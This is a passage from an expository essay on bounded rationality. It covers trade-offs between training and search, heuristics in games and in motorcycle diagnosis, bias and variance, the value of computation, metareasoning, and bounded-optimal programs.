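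Each additional search helps less, so the first hundred searches help far more than the last ninety thousand. Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached 2,873, about the same as the full network with 1,000. More search could make up for a weaker network, but it took roughly a hundred times as many searches.

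Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess without search. They had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program, evaluate 15.3 billion moves for 50 milliseconds each, which would take about 8,864 days without parallel computing. The network learned to predict these evaluations, and it played the move with the highest prediction. A lookup table would have been of little use, since only 14.7% of the positions in their test games had appeared in the training data. The network reached an Elo rating of 2,299 in a tournament where Stockfish reached 2,711.

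The teacher needs about 1.5 seconds to evaluate every legal move in a typical position. In the time it took to prepare the training data, it could have chosen about half a billion moves directly. The network therefore has to play at least that many moves before it saves any computing time, even if we ignore its weaker play and the computation needed to train it.

Researchers have since looked for similar exchange rates in language models. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, one model needed 111,300 tokens, or pieces of text, to reach a certain score on a set of difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score, about 14 times as many. That ratio is close to the figure for Hex, though tokens are only a rough measure of computation because larger models use more computation per token.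 An estimate by Toby Ord, discussed in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), was much less favourable to training. From results on a mathematics competition, he estimated that it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much computation per answer. Epoch AI is cautious about this estimate because it relies on a few points from graphs with no numbers on the horizontal axis.

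According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the exchange often works only within a few orders of magnitude. Within that range, the best amount of training depends on how the developer expects to use the model. If each question will get many attempts, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) recommends a smaller model trained on more data than usual, because each attempt then uses less compute.

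### What people learn from earlier games

People also seem to carry over decision rules from one problem to the next. Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023), in *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 600 people in 20 groups of 30. Each person played 50 different games once each, always against someone from their own group. In each game, both players chose from three options at the same time, and a table showed what each would earn for every combination of choices.

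Half the groups played games with common interests, where outcomes good for one player tended to be good for the other, and half played games with competing interests, where one player's gain tended to be the other's loss. Different heuristics suit these conditions. With common interests, a player can look for the outcome in which the worse-off player gets the most, since that outcome is reasonably good for both. With competing interests, choosing the option with the best guaranteed payoff is safer. Neither heuristic requires a player to predict what the other will do.

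Four of the 50 games were the same for everyone, and the first came after 30 other games. One of the four was a prisoner's dilemma with a third option that hardly anyone chose. If both players cooperated, each earned 8, and if both defected, each earned 3. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 9, and the cooperator earned 2. Defecting therefore earned one point more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperated or defected. Of the 300 players used to common interests, 160 cooperated, compared with 103 of the 300 used to competing interests. The common-interests players still earned more on average, 5.52 against 4.04, because more of their opponents cooperated.

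In another of the shared games, both players could earn 8 by choosing the same risky option, or each could guarantee 5 by choosing a safe one. In the common-interests groups, 193 people chose the risky option, compared with 75 in the others. The payoffs were the same for everyone, so the difference must come from the games they had played before. Players might have learned a heuristic, come to care more or less about other players' earnings, or formed different expectations of what others would do.

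Callaway and colleagues compared models of these explanations. In their own model, people choose among three kinds of heuristic, each with a mental cost. They estimated these costs from people's choices, keeping them the same for both conditions, and then calculated which mix of heuristics would earn the most in each condition after subtracting the costs. They fitted the model to the first 30 games and tested it on 16 later ones, where it correctly predicted the most common choice in 87.8% of cases.

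In the leading rival model, people reason about each other in steps, like the level-0, level-1 and level-2 negotiators in the previous section. This model was right in 83.1% of cases, or 85.5% when it included concern for the other player's earnings. A model in which people cared about others and knew exactly how those others would play was right in 76.1%. In the games with competing interests, however, the heuristic model had no statistically significant advantage over either version of the step-by-step model.

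The experiment is therefore strong evidence that past games change how people play new ones, and weaker evidence that people strike the best possible balance between payoff and effort. The researchers chose the kinds of heuristic themselves, although a neural network that could represent many more did about as well when they fitted it to people's choices. The experiment also gives an estimate of l. People earned an average of 0.43 points per game less than the best possible response to the others' actual play when interests were common, and 0.52 less when they competed. (Whether heuristics generally choose well is the subject of the next section.)

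### Is finding the heuristic the harder problem?

If an agent uses heuristics because finding the best action takes too much computation, finding the best heuristic may take too much as well. Van Rooij, Otworowska and colleagues have argued that adapting a set of heuristics to an environment can itself be intractable, meaning that the work grows too quickly with the size of the problem for a realistic agent to finish. In the experiment's games, there are far more possible rules than actions. A player chooses among three options, but a rule has to pick an option for every possible table of payoffs. Each table has 18 payoffs between 0 and 9, so there are 10¹⁸ possible tables and 3 to the power of 10¹⁸ possible rules.

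Callaway and colleagues raise this objection and reply that a player can improve her heuristic gradually, because the best heuristic depends on the whole environment, which she has been experiencing all along, whereas the best action depends on a particular game she may never have seen before. To test this, they simulated players who, after each game, shifted their mix of heuristics slightly in the direction that would have scored higher. The simulated players averaged 6.68 points in games with common interests and 5.38 in games with competing interests, compared with 6.69 and 5.43 for the calculated best mix. The learning model also predicted people's choices almost as accurately.

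This shows that an agent can tune a small set of heuristics with little effort, but the simulated players already had the three kinds and only had to adjust their settings and how often they used each. The researchers had also estimated the players' starting point from people's actual choices. The simulation doesn't address where the three kinds came from. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best set of heuristics is infeasible in practice when there are many to choose from.

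Another reply is that the agent doesn't need the best heuristic. By the break-even rule, it only needs one that saves more effort than it takes to find. A physician choosing 16 signs out of 100 for a compiled table has about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ possible selections, but if she adds signs one at a time, picking the most valuable remaining sign each time, she makes only 1,480 comparisons. Her selection may not be the best, and she has no general guarantee that it will be close, but she can estimate its average loss and check whether the table is worth using. A heuristic can also be copied, so one agent can do a long search and others can use what it found.

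### When others predict the learner

Predictors like those in the previous section also affect what an agent learns from reward. In Newcomb's problem, a woman can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how likely each outcome is, given that the agent performs the act. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is reliable, people who take one box usually find the million, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it can bring about. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so this theory recommends taking both. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement to whether the possible states of the world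 must be probabilistically independent of the acts or only causally independent of them.

A learner who has faced the problem many times doesn't need to take a position on this. If she repeats choices that have been followed by high rewards, she will take one box, because the million has followed that choice. Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that, in general, this kind of learning amounts to evidential decision theory. He calls the proof trivial but notes that people often find the result surprising.

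Bell and colleagues reach a different result because their learner assigns values to individual actions and their predictor knows only her policy, here the probability p that she will take one box. Taking one box yields 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, while taking both always yields 5 more. If she takes one box 90% of the time, that action yields 9 on average and taking both yields 14. She therefore learns to take both more often, and as she does, the predictor fills the opaque box less often. She ends up always taking both and earning 5. Her average reward at any p is 10p² + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, so she would have earned 10 by always taking one. A learner who assigned values to whole policies would compare 10 with 5 and take one box.

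A policy is ratifiable if, once the agent has adopted it and others have responded to it, none of the actions it uses is worse than any alternative. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy a learner settles on must be ratifiable if the learner's estimates of each action's value become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions with the highest estimates. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which is also the worst policy.

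They give the example of a driverless car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so careful driving looks good in the experiment. Once everyone knows that these cars always drive carefully, people start cutting in front of them. Similarly, the bicycle seller could find that dropping his price quickly brings in more sales, until customers tell each other that he always does it.

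Sometimes a learner never settles on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict his policy, goes wherever the man is more likely to be. Bell and colleagues use a version in which Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't do this. While it favours Damascus, Death is usually there and the estimate for Damascus falls, so the learner switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens.

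A learner can avoid this trap by making its choice probabilities vary smoothly with the gaps between its estimates. In simulations of a similar problem, such a learner reliably found the best policy if it reduced its random variation slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which, they proved, this kind of learner almost surely never settles.

They suspect that the same is true of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the learner. If the learner always played rock, every game would be a draw. But paper beats rock, so a learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper scores better and switches to it. The opponent then switches too, and scissors starts to look better. In their simulations, a learner that nearly always chose the action with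 the highest estimate kept switching actions, though it stayed longer with each one over time. Such a learner never repays the cost of learning once and for all, because it keeps replacing one habit with another.

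## Do calculated decisions turn out better than heuristic ones?

The break-even rule in the previous section included l, the average loss from a heuristic's worse choices. In the examples l was positive, so the heuristic had to save enough effort to make up for choosing worse. Some psychologists argue that l is often negative, which would mean that the heuristic saves effort and chooses better as well. The evidence below comes from problems where nobody adapts to the agent's choices. (A later section deals with opponents who do.)

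### Mechanics' rules against an algorithm

Kalagnanam and Henrion estimated this loss for motorcycle repairs. They took five common symptoms, each with four or six possible causes, and asked three experienced mechanics in what order to check the causes to find the fault as quickly as possible. One mechanic declined to give any rules. He claimed that looking and listening in the right way would locate the fault exactly, but he couldn't explain how, beyond citing his long experience. For the other two, A and B, they calculated the best order from each mechanic's own estimates, using the rule described earlier (lowest ratio of checking time to probability first).

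For an engine that idled badly, B checked the idle speed first, then looked for a clogged jet, then an air leak, and finally excess fuel from the pump. By his own estimates, an air leak was the most likely cause, at 53%, and took 15 minutes to check, while a clogged jet had an 11% probability and took 30 minutes. His order took 50 minutes on average, 18 more than the calculated order, which began with the air leak. Checking for the leak before the jet would by itself have saved him about 14 of those 18 minutes.

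| Expected minutes to find the fault | A's rule | A, calculated | B's rule | B, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won't start, has spark | 18.5 | 9 | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| Starts but runs irregularly | 24 | 17 | 43 | 36 |
| Won't start, no spark | 17.5 | 16.6 | 55 | 53 |
| Idles badly | 8 | 8 | 50 | 32 |
| Charging system fails | 13.5 | 13.5 | 7 | 7 |

The calculated orders reduced the expected time by an average of 16.5% for A and 12% for B, or 14% overall. Most of the reduction came from four of the ten comparisons. In the other six, calculation saved about 5% or nothing.

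Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated the expected time for both orders from the same estimates and didn't time any repairs. The algorithm finds the best possible order for any estimates it is given, so its order could not have come out slower. The 14% therefore measures how far the mechanics' rules were from the best use of their own beliefs. If those beliefs were wrong, the mechanics' rules might still have been faster in the workshop.

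Kalagnanam and Henrion tested how much this mattered by assuming that every estimate could be off by some factor. With a factor of 2.5, a check that the mechanic estimates at 15 minutes has a 70% chance of taking between 6 and 37.5 minutes. For the badly idling engine, the 70% range for the time saved stayed above zero until the factor reached about 2.5, and they report that the advantage held up to that factor for the other symptoms too. The result is fairly robust to a mechanic's imprecision about his own work, but it is less reassuring for someone who uses another mechanic's estimates, because these differed so widely between mechanics.

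The 14% also leaves out the time needed to obtain the estimates. Suppose this takes a mechanic five hours and the five symptoms are equally common. B saves an average of 5.7 minutes per repair, so he recovers the five hours after about 53 repairs. A saves an average of 3.5 minutes and needs about 86 repairs. Either of them can then memorize the calculated orders and use them as heuristics, so the experiment in effect compared rules learned from experience with rules derived from calculation.

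The mechanics may not have been trying to save time. Kalagnanam and Henrion thought it plausible that the mechanics' rules had evolved to earn more money by making the diagnosis take as long as a customer would tolerate. Both mechanics agreed that the calculated orders were feasible. Mechanic B accepted that they were better, but mechanic A rejected them because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine.

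A's preference could not have helped him in this calculation, which assumed that every check was conclusive and had a fixed cost, but it might help in other tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Meder and colleagues in which people who judged the causes correctly did better than both people who made no causal judgments and the standard benchmarks, which ignore causal structure.

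### Choosing by a single cue

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have tested heuristics in another way, by comparing the heuristics' answers with the truth. They were responding to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had studied heuristics mainly as a source of systematic error. In Gigerenzer's approach, called ecological rationality, a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment where it is used. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that using less information and computation can improve accuracy, whereas most theories of bounded rationality assume that a heuristic gives up some accuracy to save effort.

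Their best-known example is take-the-best. *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* illustrates it with the question of which of two cities is larger. If a woman has heard of only one of them, she picks that one. If she has heard of both, she considers the most informative cue she knows, perhaps whether the city has a football team. If only one city has a team, she picks it and stops, without weighing that cue against any others. Otherwise she moves on to the next cue, and if no cue distinguishes the cities, she guesses.

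Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, simulated a competition between take-the-best and several procedures that use more of the information. Studies usually compare take-the-best with multiple regression, which gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues. According to Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, take-the-best has outperformed regression in tests that use cross-validation, where researchers fit each method to some of the data and score it on the rest. Scoring on new data is essential because a flexible method can fit the old data very well and still predict new data poorly.

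Part of the explanation is that the ignored cues often couldn't have changed the answer. Suppose four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first outweighs the other three together, so whenever it separates two cities, a calculation that uses all four cues picks the same city as the first cue alone. The lower cues also can't change the answer when one city is ahead on every cue, or when it is never behind in the running count of favourable cues, taken in order of importance. For instance, if one city has only a football team and the other has only a university, and the team is the better cue, the first city wins whatever the exact weights are.

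Özgür Şimşek looked for these three conditions in 51 real datasets and found them very common. In the median dataset, as Ortmann and Spiliopoulos report it, a one-cue rule did as well as regression in about 90% of cases. This shows why take-the-best loses so little, but a rule that only agrees with regression can't beat it. How take-the-best could win depends on how prediction errors arise.

### Bias and variance

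Suppose a baker opens a second shop and wants to predict its average daily sales. Her first shop sells 50 loaves a day. The new one will in fact average 60, with a daily standard deviation of 30. She could use the heuristic "expect the same as at the first shop", or she could record sales for a few days and average them.

If we repeated this many times with different records, her predictions would have an average and a spread. Bias is the gap between her average prediction and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance of her predictions from their own average. Her expected squared error is

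bias² + variance.

(If she were predicting the sales of a single day, both methods would also suffer the day's own variance of 30² = 900.)

The heuristic always gives 50, so its bias is −10, its variance is zero and its expected squared error is 100. The average of her records has no bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance, which is 900/n with n days of records. With four days the average's error is 225, so she does better to use the heuristic. With nine days the two methods are equally accurate, and with more than nine the average is better. With 36 days, its error is 25.

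An unstable environment can have the same effect as a small sample, because old data stop being useful. Suppose the baker has 36 days of records, but roadworks kept average sales down to 40 for the first 32. The average of all her records will be about 42, with an expected squared error of 341. If she uses only the four days since the roadworks ended, the error is 225, as before. The heuristic still has an error of 100. But change can hurt a fixed rule too. If average sales rise to 80, the error of "expect 50" goes up to 900, while the average of four new days still has an error of 225.

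How much bias matters also depends on what the prediction is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the simple sum holds for squared error, but not when every mistake counts the same, however small. The baker might, for example, keep the shop if she expects to sell more than 40 loaves a day. The heuristic would then always give her the right decision, while an average of four days would give her the wrong one about 9% of the time. If she needs to sell more than 55, the heuristic has the same bias but is always wrong, while the average is wrong about 37% of the time.

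### Can a statistical model do as well?

The baker doesn't have to choose between her two methods. She can give her records a weight w and the figure from the first shop a weight 1 − w, for a prediction of

w × (average of her records) + (1 − w) × 50.

In statistics, regularization means pulling estimates towards a simple default like this so that they don't follow chance variation too closely. The bias is now −10(1 − w) and the variance is 900w²/n, so the expected squared error is 100(1 − w)² + 900w²/n. This error is smallest when the weight w is 100/(100 + 900/n).

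| Days of records | Always predict 50 | Average of the records | Best weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 225 | 69 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 36 | 100 | 25 | 20 |

The mixture can always match the heuristic, because with a weight of zero it is the heuristic. With the best weight, it beats both methods in every row. Bayesian statisticians do something similar when they start from a prior belief, which in this case would be that the new shop will resemble the old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they introduce this bias on purpose because it can improve the overall prediction.

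But to find the best weight, the baker would have to know how much the two shops differ, which is what she is trying to learn. With four days of records, any weight up to about 0.6 still gives a better prediction than the heuristic. If she trusts her records too much and uses a weight of 0.8, her error is 148.

Beating ordinary regression therefore doesn't show that heuristics beat calculation in general. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos also cite work by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues in which heuristics compared well with machine-learning methods, even with a lot of data. Many of those methods include some regularization, so this result is harder to dismiss. However, Ortmann and Spiliopoulos attribute the heuristics' success to overfitting by the competing models, and how much a model overfits depends on how well it is tuned. If a well-tuned model and a heuristic do equally well, the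 agent should still prefer the heuristic, because it takes less effort.

### Small and large worlds

L. J. Savage intended his version of expected utility theory for small worlds, where an agent can list in advance all its options, everything that might happen and every consequence. He distinguished these from large worlds, where an agent can't list them all.

Kalagnanam and Henrion's test used a small world in which each symptom had a short list of causes, exactly one part was faulty, and every check gave a definite answer. The mechanic who declined to give rules seems to have worked in a larger world, where an engine could make sounds that weren't on any list.

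An agent in a large world can calculate only within a simplified model, and the best choice in the model may be a poor one outside it. If the baker's model leaves out the possibility that a rival will open across the street, estimating her average sales more precisely won't make up for the omission.

Gigerenzer recommends heuristics when the probabilities or utilities are unknown, the agent has several goals, or the problem is ill-defined. He compares the mind to a toolbox in which no tool, whether logic, statistics or heuristics, is always best. His argument gives an agent a reason to distrust precise calculations in such situations, but it doesn't show that any particular heuristic will do well, since the agent may not know whether that heuristic suits the environment.

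Some heuristics estimate a number that the agent lacks. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos describe a proposal by Timothy Pleskac and Ralph Hertwig that people who don't know their chance of winning a gamble infer it from the size of the prize. If a $2 ticket could win $1,000, they guess that the chance is about 1 in 500, which would make the bet fair. This can work because competition tends to push the prices of gambles towards those of fair bets. But if the organizer keeps half the ticket money, the real chance is 1 in 1,000, half of what they guessed.

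Decision theory can reveal inconsistencies even where it can't find the best choice. The blog post *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) defends it as a logic of consistent choice under uncertainty, and so as a benchmark that shows where human heuristics are inconsistent. On this view, people's failure to follow the theory doesn't refute it. The benchmark exposed such an inconsistency in B's order for the badly idling engine, which conflicted with his own estimates. Once he saw why, he agreed that the calculated order was better for saving time. But his estimates could have been wrong even if his order had been consistent with them.

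### Does the ideal have to come first?

Users of the forum LessWrong have discussed whether we need such a benchmark to judge heuristics at all. The post that started the discussion, *Decision theories as heuristics*, claims that people often treat causal and evidential decision theory as heuristics without realizing it. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, a careful causal decision theorist might not rule out that her choice affects what is in the boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque one may hold $1,000,000, so she should take only the opaque box if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that her choice affects its contents. An evidential decision theorist might take both boxes after considering all the evidence against backward causation. The familiar answers (both boxes for the causal theory, one for the evidential) come from applying each theory quickly to the most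 obvious features of the case.

Nate Soares, whose writing on Newcomb-like problems the post discusses, replied that a small doubt about causation is beside the point. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper and sends one to a distant star. Anyone who reads the remaining slip learns what is on the distant one, although neither slip affects the other. The predictor's choice and the agent's are connected in a similar way, and Soares thought that causal decision theory goes wrong because it leaves out such connections. He wanted to work out the ideal procedure first, because until then we don't know what our heuristics are approximating or how well.

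The post's author answered that we can judge a heuristic by how well it performs, which requires only a model of the world and of what we value. He was open to the idea that studying the ideal might be more useful, but didn't think it had to come first.

The tests of take-the-best support him, because researchers could rank it against regression by counting correct answers, without a theory of ideal inference. The motorcycle study supports his critics on a narrower point. Timing B's repairs would have shown that his rule took 50 minutes, but without the ideal, someone would have had to try some of the other 23 possible orders to learn that 32 was possible. The ideal showed how much B could improve and when he could stop looking for a faster order.

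Both sides accepted the absent-minded driver as a clear example of a problem that an ideal theory must handle, and it involves no other agents. A man must leave the motorway at the second of two junctions to get home. Getting home is worth 4 to him, leaving at the first junction is worth 0, and missing both is worth 1. The junctions look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he plans never to leave, he gets 1. But when he reaches a junction, he may reason that he is equally likely to be at either, so leaving is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He would reason the same way at the first junction, so he would leave there and get 0.

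If he instead continues with probability p at each junction, he gets 4p(1 − p) + p² on average, which peaks at 1⅓ when p = ⅔. Someone could find this rule by testing different values of p, without knowing what was wrong with the driver's reasoning. That is a point in favour of judging by performance. But the test wouldn't explain the mistake, and the driver might repeat it in a problem that nobody had tested.

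In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) worry mainly that good results in testing may not carry over to new situations, especially for very capable AI systems. They describe an algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. It would have done so in a simulation, but on real hardware it used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They therefore want a theory that explains why a procedure should be expected to choose well. The evidence on heuristics gives their worry some support, because cross-validation tests a rule only on new cases from the same dataset, and the baker's rule did badly after the environment changed.

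A theory doesn't remove this problem by itself, because even a perfect procedure needs correct information about the new situation. The theory Soares and Fallenstein wanted also didn't exist when they wrote. One option they considered, in case it wasn't ready in time, was to have the AI system work out which decision theory people would choose if they had longer to think. They noted that people would first have to trust the system to make that judgment.

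Judging by performance has a problem too, because someone has to decide what counts as performing well. In the post *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and a co-author argue that no definition they know of both respects an agent's ultimate goals and gives it much guidance. Under one candidate definition, a heuristic performs well if its results approach a good level quickly enough over many decisions. The baker can use this standard when choosing how many loaves to bake each morning, because she can check her results and adjust. It helps her much less in deciding whether to open the second shop, a choice she may face only once.

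## When does further thinking repay its cost?

Before the baker decides whether to open a second shop, she has to decide how long to think about it. The break-even rule for learning doesn't help her here, because it spreads the effort of learning a heuristic over many uses, and she may face this choice only once. She needs to know whether another hour of thinking would improve this decision by more than the hour is worth.

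### The value of a computation

Suppose she is choosing between two premises. She knows A is worth $100,000 to her. B is worth either $60,000 or $120,000, with equal chance, depending on how some figures she already has work out. If she had to choose now, she would take A, because B is worth only $90,000 on average. If she works through the figures first, she will take B when it turns out to be worth $120,000 and A otherwise, which gives her ½ × $120,000 + ½ × $100,000 = $110,000 on average. The work improves her expected result by $10,000, so she should do it if it costs less than that.

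The value of computation is this improvement minus the cost of the thinking:

value of computation = expected value of the option chosen after the step − value of the option that now looks best − cost of the step.

Now suppose B could be worth only 60 or 95. She would take A in both cases. Working through the figures would improve her estimate of B but wouldn't change her choice, so it is worth nothing to her, even if it takes no effort.

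Thinking is worth more when the options' values are more uncertain. If B were worth either 0 or 180, its average would still be 90, but finding out which would improve her expected result by 40. Thinking is also worth more when the options look equally good. In the original example, the gain would rise to 15 if A were worth 90 and fall to 0.5 if A were worth 119. But thinking about a close choice can still waste time. If A is worth 90 and B is worth either 89 or 91, finding out which gains only 0.5, so she might as well choose at random.

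Most thinking leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a rough calculation has an 80% chance of being right about B. If the result is favourable, B is worth 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 60 = 108 on average, so she takes it. Otherwise she takes A. Her expected payoff is 104, so the rough calculation is worth 4 instead of 10. If it were right only two thirds of the time, B would be no better than A even after a favourable result, and the calculation would be worth nothing.

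In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz proposed that medical programs should control their own reasoning by weighing the value of the action it leads to against the drawbacks of further reasoning. These include delay and a physician's difficulty in following how the program reached its recommendation. A simpler method could therefore be the better choice even if it takes just as long.

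These two parts can depend on each other, as the ventilator case shows. The utilities there were 70 for treating a patient in respiratory failure and 10 for leaving that patient untreated, and 60 for treating a patient not in failure and 100 for leaving that patient untreated. Suppose a program could settle the diagnosis, but each minute it runs lowers the value of treating a patient in failure by 5 points. If the probability of failure is 0.4, acting at once is worth 64 and acting on a certain diagnosis is worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 100 = 88, a gain of 24. Waiting loses an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 points a minute, so the physician should wait up to 12 minutes. If the probability is 0.9, a certain diagnosis gains only 4 points and waiting loses 4.5 points a minute, so she should wait no more than 53 seconds.

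When delay is this harmful, a quick method can be worth more than a full analysis, even if the physician knows its answer is not the best one. In the proceedings version of the paper, Horvitz divides quick methods into approximations, which have a known margin of error, and heuristics, whose performance is uncertain. By this definition, researchers can turn a heuristic into an approximation by studying how it performs.

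### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

Metareasoning is reasoning about what to reason about and for how long. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied it to single steps of a search, such as examining one more position in a chess game. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, describes Russell and Wefald's method as doing some of the metareasoning in advance, so that the program can quickly estimate how each computation would affect its choice of action. The program can then carry out the most valuable computation, update its estimates and repeat, until no computation seems worth the time it takes.

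This procedure's weakness is that it values each step as if the program had to act immediately afterwards. Suppose the value of the baker's second premises, B, comes from commuters and office workers. Each group is equally likely to be worth 20 or 60, and she can calculate either group's value at a cost of 1. B is worth 80 on average, so A is still ahead at 100. If she calculates the commuters' value and it is 60, B's average rises to 100, which is no better than A. One calculation alone can't improve her choice, so an agent that looks only one step ahead takes A without calculating anything.

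But if the first share is 60, the second calculation is worth doing, because B will turn out to be worth 80 or 120, and finding out which gains her 10 before the calculation's cost. She has an even chance of getting that far, so planning both steps gains 5 on average and costs 1.5, for a net gain of 3.5. An agent could avoid the mistake by evaluating sequences of computations rather than single ones, but there are many more sequences than steps, so the metareasoning takes longer.

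### Deciding how long to decide

The baker has ignored the cost of working out the value of computation. Suppose that going through the figures would cost 4 and gain 10, for a net gain of 6. If establishing this would cost her 7, she would do better to go through the figures without asking whether it is worthwhile. But to know that, she would seem to need to estimate the value of the estimate. This is a regress, in which each decision about thinking seems to need a further decision about how much to think about it.

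The simplest solution is a fixed stopping rule, such as "spend one day on the figures, then decide". The rule takes no effort to apply, and if it is wrong by a few hours, she loses little. Programmers do something similar when they limit how many moves ahead a chess program looks. Russell and Subramanian accept that such rules have proved useful but complain that nobody has a theory of which are best.

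A program can also learn when to stop thinking if each new decision carries a penalty. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games by choosing among learned routines, each of which runs for a while before the program chooses again. Every switch to a new routine incurs a penalty η. If a routine has a probability κ of continuing after each step, it lasts 1/(1 − κ) steps on average, and the penalty averages η(1 − κ) per step (ignoring the discounting of later penalties). With η set to 10, the penalty is 10 per step for a routine that always ends after one step, and 1 per step for a routine with a 90% chance of continuing. During training, the program becomes more likely to drop a routine only if it expects switching to improve its results by more than η. Someone still has to choose η, and if it is too high, the program will keep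 following routines that have stopped working.

Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, calls the regress "Hamlet's problem" and responds by giving up the demand for the best possible stopping point. He treats an analysis as an argument for an action, which a fuller analysis can defeat. His example is whether to rent an Alfa Romeo on a business trip. He puts the chance that his department will pay at 40%. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving, he values the rental at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, for an average of 3.4. A cheap car is worth 2, so he has an argument for the Alfa. Then he remembers that his chairman will be annoyed, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4 and the average to 0.8. The second argument takes account of everything the first did, plus the chairman's annoyance, so it defeats the first, and he should rent the cheap car.

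Further arguments could reverse the decision again. Whenever time runs out, he acts on whichever argument is undefeated at that point. He could still reason about whether to extend the analysis, but he doesn't have to, and at some level, he says, "one has to take one's chances".

Loui illustrates his break with tradition by imagining a call from San Francisco airport to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Raiffa asks him to list every relevant difference between the possible outcomes. Loui has no time for this and may be paying for the call, so Raiffa tells him to list only the important ones. Loui asks how important they have to be. Raiffa could suggest that they model the expected utility of leaving things out, or that they start with whatever comes to mind and improve the model later. Loui thinks the second reply is the sensible one.

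His approach ends the regress, but it makes his decision depend on the order in which he thinks of the considerations. If his flight had landed later and he had stopped after the first argument, he would have rented the Alfa. He also has no good way to argue for stopping before time runs out. As he points out, if he had an argument for acting now, he would have to ask whether to look for a counterargument first.

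### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian judge an agent's program by its results across all the decisions it will face, rather than by whether the agent thought for the right length of time in each one. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment.

Suppose a firm chooses premises for many clients. In half the cases B is worth 60 or 120, as in the first example, and in the other half it is worth 60 or 95. A is always worth 100, and calculating B's value costs 4. The firm can also pay m for a preliminary estimate that reveals which type of case it has.

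| Program | Average value of choice | Average cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calculate | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always calculate | 105 | 4 | 101 |
| Estimate first, calculate only where useful | 105 | 2 + m | 103 − m |

If the estimate costs less than 2, the third program is the best of the three. If it costs 2.5, the firm is better off calculating every time, even though half of its calculations are useless. Each program's cost includes the cost of metareasoning, so the firm can compare the three programs without adding another level of reasoning to each decision.

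The table also shows how bounded optimality differs from other standards that Russell and Subramanian discuss. A perfectly rational agent would get 105, because it would choose correctly without spending any time. A calculatively rational agent makes the choice that was right when it started thinking, however long that takes. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality, their interpretation of Good's Type II rationality, would require the firm to calculate in exactly the right cases, for a result of 103. No program can achieve this if telling the cases apart takes any time, whereas bounded optimality requires only a result that some program can reach.

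Finding the best program can be as hard as finding the best heuristic. The firm can spread that work over many clients, but the baker has only one decision to make. The best program also depends on how often calculation is useless. If that share rises from half of cases to 80%, always calculating brings in 98, and never calculating is the best of the three programs when an estimate costs 2.5. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrate this with an automated mail-sorting facility. For more complicated cases, they propose a weaker standard modelled on how computer scientists compare the efficiency of algorithms.

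### Computation as part of utility

So far we have subtracted the cost of thinking from the value of the decision. The model of an agent that chooses among programs, described in the first section, allows thinking to affect utility in other ways. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, define the expected utility of a program M as

Σ Pr(s, t) u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)).

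Here t is the agent's input, s is the state of the world, M(s, t) is the program's output, and C(M, s, t) measures the program's complexity, such as its running time, memory use or the difficulty of discovering it. The utility u can depend on complexity in any way. In one example with a deadline, computation reduces utility by 10 if the program takes more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million) and otherwise has no effect on it.

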